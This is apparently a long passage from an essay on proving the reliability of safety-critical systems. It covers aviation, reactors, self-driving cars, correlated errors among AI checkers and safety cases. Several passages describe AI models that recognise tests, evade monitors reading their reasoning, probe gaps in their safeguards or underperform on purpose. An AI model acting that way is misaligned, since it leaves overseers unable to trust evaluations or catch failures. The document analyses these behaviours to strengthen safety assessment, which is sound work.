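Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test record. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's operating records usually leave the mode out. If a customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail repeatedly, even though every other input matches the records. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

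Attackers make the mismatch far worse because they choose the inputs. An input that occurs once in a trillion ordinary tasks hardly affects the measured failure rate, but someone who finds it can send it every day. Ladkin and Littlewood observe that a malicious insider who knew how to trigger the maintenance mode could keep the software unavailable almost continuously. Many AI agents read web pages and messages written by strangers, so a clean record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how often they would fail under attack.

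Frequent new versions also limit how much evidence a company can gather about each model. OpenAI published system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 75 days later. If the company in the example replaced its model that often, having no catastrophes during one model's whole time in service would show only that they came no more than once every 25 days. Some of the evidence may well carry over between versions, but the company would have to show why.

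### Models that recognize tests

A valve works the same way in a test as in service, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and act differently. OpenAI looks for signs of this in what it calls verbalized metagaming, a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to also consider the remaining failures, the evidence that the model recognized evaluations, and the limits of monitoring.

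OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than the previous release of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which weakens the assumption that testers notice every failure.

If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99 tests in every 100, only the remaining test provides evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize one. A million clean trials then provide only as much evidence as 10,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, the trials set no limit on failures in real use. Even the 10,000 may provide less evidence than they seem to, because the tests the model fails to recognize are probably the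 ones most like everyday work, while a chance to cause a catastrophe is unusual and hard to stage convincingly.

A model that recognizes a test may still behave the same way outside it, just as a driver may drive normally in front of an examiner. But the assessor needs other evidence that it does. Reading the model's reasoning provides only some of that evidence, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Observing the model on real tasks avoids the need to stage a test, but it exposes the public to the risk while the company collects the evidence.

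### Why the numbers work for self-driving cars

Collecting evidence through public use is easier to accept when each accident is small. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They applied the rule of three to the US rate of about 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

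Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the estimate. Even with no deaths, that distance would only just show that they matched the national death rate of a decade earlier, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo also advises against comparing its cars with a national average, because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

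The evidence is far stronger for more frequent accidents. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's estimates of how often human drivers crash on comparable streets and to the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
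| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's cars did have crashes, but few enough to show that they crash less often than human drivers. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate is very unlikely to be above 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. In September 2026, Waymo reported 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82 percent.

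These are the company's own figures, but the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar result over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an injury crash rate 81 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower overall but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

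Three features of driving make such a bound attainable. Crashes are common enough to count, and they leave evidence such as injuries and deployed airbags. Most harm only a few people, so a city can let self-driving cars build up a driving record and stop them if the early results are bad. Human drivers provide a benchmark, so the cars need to beat a known rate rather than come close to zero. A technology whose first serious accident could kill thousands of people has none of these advantages.

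Even here, the bound covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. They run on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the cities in Waymo's data get little snow. The mileage is also weaker evidence about events that affect the whole fleet at once. In December 2025 a substation fire darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, but the staff couldn't keep up with the requests. Several cars stopped at the same intersections and held up traffic. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, notes that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash or an injury. That is a good result, but it comes from one power cut, and estimating the risk that the whole fleet fails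 together depends more on how many such events it has been through than on how many miles it has driven.

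## Checking whether the safeguards can fail together

Nobody can test an aircraft system long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, so manufacturers support that figure mainly through redundancy. Redundancy means using several safeguards so that one can fail without an accident. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1956 he described how to get dependable results from unreliable vacuum tubes by running the same data through several machines and accepting the majority's answer. Engineers soon found that redundancy also let them calculate levels of reliability that they could not measure.

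Suppose a plant has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, they fail together once in a million demands. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 3 million tests of the pair without a joint failure. Showing that each safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes only 3,000 tests of each without a failure, but getting from those results to one in a million requires assuming that the safeguards are independent.

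### One cause, four engines

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. The ash clogged all four engines, and they stopped one after another. They restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta. A 747 can fly fairly safely on a single engine, and engineers had considered the loss of all four on one flight practically impossible. Airlines taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

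Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The cause can come from inside the system. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 that had trouble with several engines on one flight because the same maintenance staff had left the seals out of the oil lines on all three. On the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. Its backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason almost at once.

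### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for such failures is the beta-factor model, which splits a safeguard's failures into those that happen separately and those that come from a shared cause. If Q is the chance that one safeguard fails on demand and β is the shared fraction of its failures, the chance that two identical safeguards both fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both safeguards, and the second is the probability that they fail separately at the same time. With Q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10 percent, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The pair therefore fails about once in 9,900 demands, roughly 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Adding a third safeguard changes only the second term, which is already tiny.

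| Safeguards | No failures shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If two safeguards share 10 percent of their failures, adding a third of the same kind reduces the risk by less than 1 percent. Cutting the shared fraction to 5 percent instead would nearly halve the risk.

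PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models* explains that the model assumes a shared cause disables every safeguard in the group. This is crude, because a real cause may disable only two of three safeguards. More detailed models give each outcome its own probability, but they need more data, and data on joint failures are scarce.

The combined failure rate will be within a factor of two of the one-in-a-million figure only if no more than about 0.1 percent of failures are shared. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 recorded failures, none of them shared. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 demands takes 3 million demands to produce that many failures, so showing independence requires as much testing as assuming it was meant to avoid.

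Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion for software. In one example, three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times higher, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, but reject it for programming errors because these come from human reasoning, and no law of physics prevents two people from making the same mistake.

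### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers try to avoid shared causes of failure by building redundant parts differently, in the hope that different designs have different weaknesses. In software, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

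The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed 7 in 10,000 tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

Students at both universities made mistakes in the same parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

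Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers without a disciplined development process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They said their own experiments were more rigorous and had found few identical faults.

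Knight and Leveson answered their critics in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that none of the UCLA experiments had tested whether programs failed independently. The latest UCLA experiment had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short specification. Their most telling point was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group analyzed 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

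The reply shows that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. All these experiments used students and short programs, so they do not show how far professional teams would fall short of independence on a large system. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among versions still reduced failures, but by much less than independence would predict. A vote among three versions failed about 4 times in 100,000, some 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

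### When an added safeguard adds risk

An extra safeguard can do harm, a possibility the calculations so far leave out. Dulac and colleagues report that in 1966 a zirconium part, added to make the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan safer, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow argued that redundancy makes a system more complex and so creates interactions that nobody planned. Nichols and Wildavsky (1987), in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, found many such interactions in American plants, where the regulator tended to add a safety device wherever it saw an opportunity. Insulation that protected workers from hot pipes also hid cracks from inspectors. Security doors delayed experts trying to get in during the Three Mile Island accident. To protect pipes against an earthquake that might never come, plants fitted them with dampers called snubbers, and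 one inspector complained that "Four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers." The snubbers could fail themselves, and they held the pipes so rigidly that heating and cooling put more stress on them every time the reactor started up or shut down.

An extra part also adds ways for the system to fail. Downer gives a deliberately extreme example of an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

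| Engines | Chance of an explosion | Chance that all fail without an explosion | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

The two extra engines nearly eliminate the danger of losing all power, but they double the number that can explode. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far lower probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would be with four.

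People can also weaken a safeguard by relying on one another. In a 2004 paper on why more guards might make nuclear sites less secure, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that when several people share responsibility for a task, each may expect the others to do it. He called this problem social shirking. If two inspectors each assume that the other has checked a valve, they may provide less protection than one inspector who knows that nobody else will check it.

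Sagan's remaining concern was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks. Perrow similarly suggested that people get used to a certain level of risk, and when safety improves in one place, they become less careful in another. Designers may overcompensate too. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, NASA engineers knew that the rubber seals in its booster rockets were troublesome, but the backup for each seal reassured them.

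These cases show that a new safeguard can raise the risk, but not how often it does. Critics picked them because something went wrong, and nobody keeps a matching list of accidents that redundant parts prevented. Nichols and Wildavsky wanted regulators to work out how each device would affect the whole plant before requiring it, but even they did not think adding devices was always unsafe. Dulac and colleagues add that Perrow treated redundancy as almost the only way to improve safety, when engineers can often remove a hazard instead of guarding against it.

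### AI models that make the same mistakes

Redundancy has become attractive again because AI has made it cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with having language models write many versions of a program. Developers also routinely have one AI model check another's work, but this adds a second safeguard only if the checker catches the mistakes the first model makes.

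Different models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

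Adding more models therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

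Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test with clear right answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a legal exam. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

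Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. That is about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Even so, a safety claim that depends on several models not all failing at once needs a count of how often they all failed together.

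### Choosing a checker from another company

A common remedy is to use a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by giving pairs of models the same true and false claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

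p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their written answers and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher.

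The formula helps explain why. The table applies it to two models with equal error rates.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Switching to a checker from a different model family helps, but halving both models' error rates helps more, and the benefit could easily disappear if the new checker is less accurate. When errors are rare, the first term almost vanishes and the correlation plays the same role as β. Two models that each err once in 1,000 times, with a correlation of 0.26, would err together about once in 3,800 times, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent. Nobody has measured whether the correlation stays that high for such rare errors.

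A company that has one model check another needs to know how often the checker misses that particular agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one task in 1,000, and its checker misses 1 percent of the mistakes in a general test set. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one uncaught mistake in 100,000 tasks. But if the checker misses 40 percent of the agent's mistakes, because both models misunderstand the same things, the true rate is one in 2,500.

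All of these studies measured ordinary errors on questions with short answers. They provide little evidence about long tasks and none about an agent that is looking for gaps in its safeguards.

### What to ask for as evidence of independence

A reviewer can begin by asking for a list of everything the safeguards have in common. An NRC report on reactor risk models puts components in the same group if they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because the same cause could disable them all. For the 747's engines, the list would have included the air they took in. For AI models, it should include the company that trained them, the model they derive from, their training data, the instructions they receive, and any person who reviews the work of more than one of them.

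The reviewer should next examine the company's record of safeguard failures. If the company has recorded 30 failures and none was shared, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 percent for the shared fraction. A safety claim that depends on a limit of 1 percent requires about 300 recorded failures, none of them shared. Records from similar equipment elsewhere can help if that equipment is maintained in the same way and operates in the same surroundings. The company should also recalculate its risk estimate with 10 percent of failures shared, so that the reviewer can see how much of the claimed safety depends on assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

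Tests should put both safeguards under the same stress, such as a power cut, a fire or a badly written procedure, and should try the second safeguard on cases where the first failed. For AI, that means collecting the agent's real mistakes, having people confirm them, and counting how many the checker misses. When nobody knows the right answers, a partial check proposed by Gorbett and colleagues is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the test, but it misses every case in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

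The reviewer should also ask what changed when the company added the safeguard. The safeguard may have introduced new equipment that can fail, or led the company to cut inspections, run the system harder or give staff less time to check each result.

If the company has tested each safeguard separately but has no evidence about how they fail together, the reviewer can conclude only that both fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails alone. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands could therefore fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands, the same rate as for a single safeguard.

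## Comparing risk models and safety cases with the accident record

The risk estimate for a whole plant uses thousands of numbers, including how often two safeguards fail together. Engineers combine these numbers through probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates an accident's probability from the probabilities of the events that could lead to it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that such assessments had made reactors look far safer than they were. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues answered these critics for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016). They describe the method as a way of asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

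### A small event tree

An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years on average, a rate that Siu and colleagues use as an example. The other numbers here are invented. The plant has two diesel generators, and both fail together about once in every 1,000 times it needs them. The crew then has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and fails one time in five.

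| After outside power fails | Calculation | Rate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.999 | 0.04995 | Core safe |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.8 | 0.00004 | Core safe |
| Both fail, and power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

This path damages the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such paths to get the plant's core damage frequency.

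The figure for the generators comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its possible causes. If each generator fails once in 100 demands and 10 percent of those failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 1,000 demands. If the analyst instead assumes that the generators fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands, and the estimated frequency of core damage by this path falls tenfold, to once in a million years.

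Omitting a path can distort the estimate more. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside supply, submerges both generators and keeps the crew from restoring power. That path is 100 times as likely as the one in the table, and every number in the table could be correct even though the table omits it.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee a complete list of paths. Analysts have often added a path only after an event or a new study drew attention to it. For example, analysts developed detailed fire models after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. In 1990 a French study found that, in some conditions, core damage could be about as likely in a reactor that was shut down or running at low power as in one at full power. In 2016 the American regulator had models of every operating plant, but most covered only faults that began in the plant's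 own equipment while the reactor was running at power.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study, which the regulator published in October 1975, was the first comprehensive assessment of this kind. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. According to the press release, someone living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident.

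Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the regulator with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In 1977 the regulator set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In its September 1978 report, the group called the study a substantial advance and praised its general method. But the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It blamed a shortage of data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and some questionable statistics. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and made the risk look lower than the evidence warranted.

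The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979, ten weeks before part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for the overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the method to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but if they quoted the study's overall results, they had to mention how hard it is to trust estimates "well below the values set by experience".

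### Five melted cores

By 2011 the cores of five commercial power reactors had melted in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate in the 1975 study. The study's rate implies 0.7 expected melts over that period and, if melts are independent, about a one-in-1,100 chance of five or more.

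One tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, though, so they were not independent. Counting them as one accident raises the chance of three or more accidents to about 4 percent. In addition, the study described American reactors, which had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years by Siu and colleagues' count. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was 17 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against applying the 1975 figure worldwide, but it does not refute the figure for the reactors the study described.

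Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* puts the world total at more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021. Adding five years of operation by about 420 reactors brings the total to roughly 21,000 by the end of 2026, and no power reactor has melted down since Fukushima. The average interval between accidents depends heavily on what counts as one. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents, while Visualizing Energy counts ten events that damaged a core.

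| What counts | Number | Reactor-years per event, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents on the industry's list | 2 | 10,500 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 7,000 |
| Melted cores in those three accidents | 5 | 4,200 |
| All events with core damage, Fukushima counted once | 10 | 2,100 |

The right count is five for estimating how many reactors will melt down, but three for estimating how often a site will have such an accident. A company that promises to prevent core damage but quotes the first row is using a figure for a different kind of accident.

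Estimates of the core damage rate made after Fukushima range from about one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 600. The highest rate comes from treating the three Fukushima melts as independent and comparing them only with reactors that had similar containment buildings. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on which database they used. At their estimated rate, the roughly 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima had about a 17 percent chance of passing without a melt, so the absence of one is weak evidence that reactors have become safer.

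Few meltdowns have occurred, so Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette studied a wider range of accidents in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. They measured accidents by their cost in dollars, which let them compare events across the whole nuclear fuel cycle. They had more than three times as many accidents to work with as studies that relied on the official international severity scale. A larger sample gives a steadier estimate, but most of the added events were far smaller than a meltdown. Using them to predict another accident on the scale of Fukushima requires assuming that small and large accidents follow a common pattern.

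### Whether old accidents count against new reactors

Siu and colleagues object that all such counts treat reactors as "exchangeable", as though every plant had the same design and operating conditions and never changed. Estimates for American plants differ by more than a factor of ten, and owners have made many improvements since 1979, some because a risk assessment revealed a weakness. This is a fair objection to applying the world average to any one plant. But the American estimates that Siu and colleagues collected averaged about one core damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the same as in 1975, although the newer assessments covered more kinds of accident.

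After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that if a meltdown in another design is irrelevant, so are the years in which other designs ran safely. A manufacturer that excludes Fukushima from its record therefore can't count 21,000 reactor-years of experience, and may be left with a few hundred.

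### What the models missed at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside electricity, and the tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Downer reports that the plant's safety assessments relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and the independence of those generators. As with the flood in the invented example, one cause disabled several safeguards that the analysis had treated as independent. The reactors also stood close together, so the same wave threatened all of them, a danger that is easy to miss when each reactor is modeled separately.

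According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, other countries usually respond to a nuclear accident by saying that they don't build reactors that way, that they don't run them that way, or that they understand the physics. The World Nuclear Association's account emphasizes that the Fukushima reactors were old and the tsunami was huge. Siu and colleagues argue that risk assessments are not predictions, so an accident that follows a very unlikely path does not necessarily prove the assessment wrong.

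Any of these explanations may be true, but taken together they mean that few accidents could ever count against an estimate. A regulator can't treat an estimate as an upper limit if no accident would lead analysts to raise it. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large gap between the models' estimates and the accident record should make analysts reexamine their methods.

Since the Fukushima accident, Japan has required plant owners to publish risk assessments. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for 11 Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same type and generation. It leaves out earthquakes, tsunamis and internal floods to make the figures comparable. The Japanese estimates average one core damage accident in about 400,000 reactor-years, compared with one in about 42,000 for the American reactors.

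No single difference in equipment explained the gap. An extra safety facility that Japanese plants added after Fukushima cut the estimated risk only by about half, and many other features were common in both countries. Some Japanese failure rates for pumps and generators were up to ten times lower than the American ones, but Narukawa and colleagues could not work out how much of the gap this caused. They concluded that the low figures reflect data and modeling choices and do not directly measure safety. Many of the Japanese plants reported even lower figures in 2004. Their calculated risk has since risen even though they added safety equipment, which suggests that the earlier assessments were too optimistic.

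### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An estimate of one accident in 400,000 reactor-years holds only if the analysis behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the accident if the report's argument is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of the accident, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total, which would still be at least one in a million.

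The chance that a reactor assessment contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals apply, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. An assessment can also fail because its theory is wrong or because its model leaves out something important, as at Fukushima. None of these rates comes from reactor assessments, which have more reviewers than most papers but also many more places to make a mistake.

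One objection is that uncertainty could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. That could be so for an estimate of 50 percent, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. Another objection is that the problem is hopeless if every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong. But two teams that use the same data or overlook the same hazard give much less protection than two independent arguments would, and the same is true of two similar safeguards.

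The floor depends on how likely the accident would be if the analysis were wrong. For reactors, the accident record gives a rough estimate. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana on Westinghouse's claim of about one core melt per two million reactor-years for its AP1000 design. An assessor might be 99 percent sure of that analysis and think that, if it is wrong, AP1000 cores would melt about as often as those of past reactors, or once in 4,000 reactor-years. The overall estimate would then be about one melt in 330,000 reactor-years, six times the claimed rate. To keep it within twice the claimed rate, the assessor would have to be about 99.8 percent sure.

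No record can show how likely an unprecedented accident would be if the argument against it were wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. This figure cannot be taken literally, because nobody can be that sure of an argument. A mistake in the argument would not make the disaster likely, but how unlikely it would remain is largely a matter of judgment, so we cannot calculate the right figure just by allowing for mistakes.

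### What risk models do well

The best defense of risk assessment is that it finds weak points even when its estimate of total risk is unreliable. Lewis's group had criticized the 1975 study's numbers, but he said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that it had also recommended much wider use of the method to direct research and regulation toward a plant's real weaknesses.

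The 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified some of the dangers that later contributed to accidents. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but the study showed that small leaks could contribute more to the total risk because they were more likely. It also drew attention to human error and to equipment that the industry did not classify as safety equipment. The accident at Three Mile Island combined a small leak with operator mistakes. Later assessments identified the complete loss of electrical power as a major danger decades before it occurred at Fukushima.

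Comparisons between risk estimates are more reliable than the totals because many of the errors affect both sides equally. In the invented event tree, a new power line that halves the chance of electricity returning too late also halves the risk from that path, whether the generators fail together once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000. At four of the 11 reactors in the Japanese assessments, emergency cooling switches automatically to a second source of water when the first runs low. At the others an operator has to make the switch, and a failure at this stage contributes more to the estimated risk. An owner can act on that finding without trusting the total for any of the plants.

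Even the ranking covers only the accident paths that someone included in the model. The new power line would not protect a plant whose main danger is a flood left out of the model. A regulator can therefore use a risk model to decide what to fix first, but needs other evidence before using the model's total risk estimate to decide whether to allow the plant.

### How engineers build a safety case

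Event trees leave out some things that matter to safety, so many regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer begins during design by listing hazards, assessing each one and deciding how to control it. The developer then adds to the case as the system develops and keeps it up to date until the system is retired.

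*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a major cyberattack". Evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the developer might argue that a major attack requires certain skills and present tests in which the model did not show them. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the claim if correct, such as the possibility that the model did badly on purpose.

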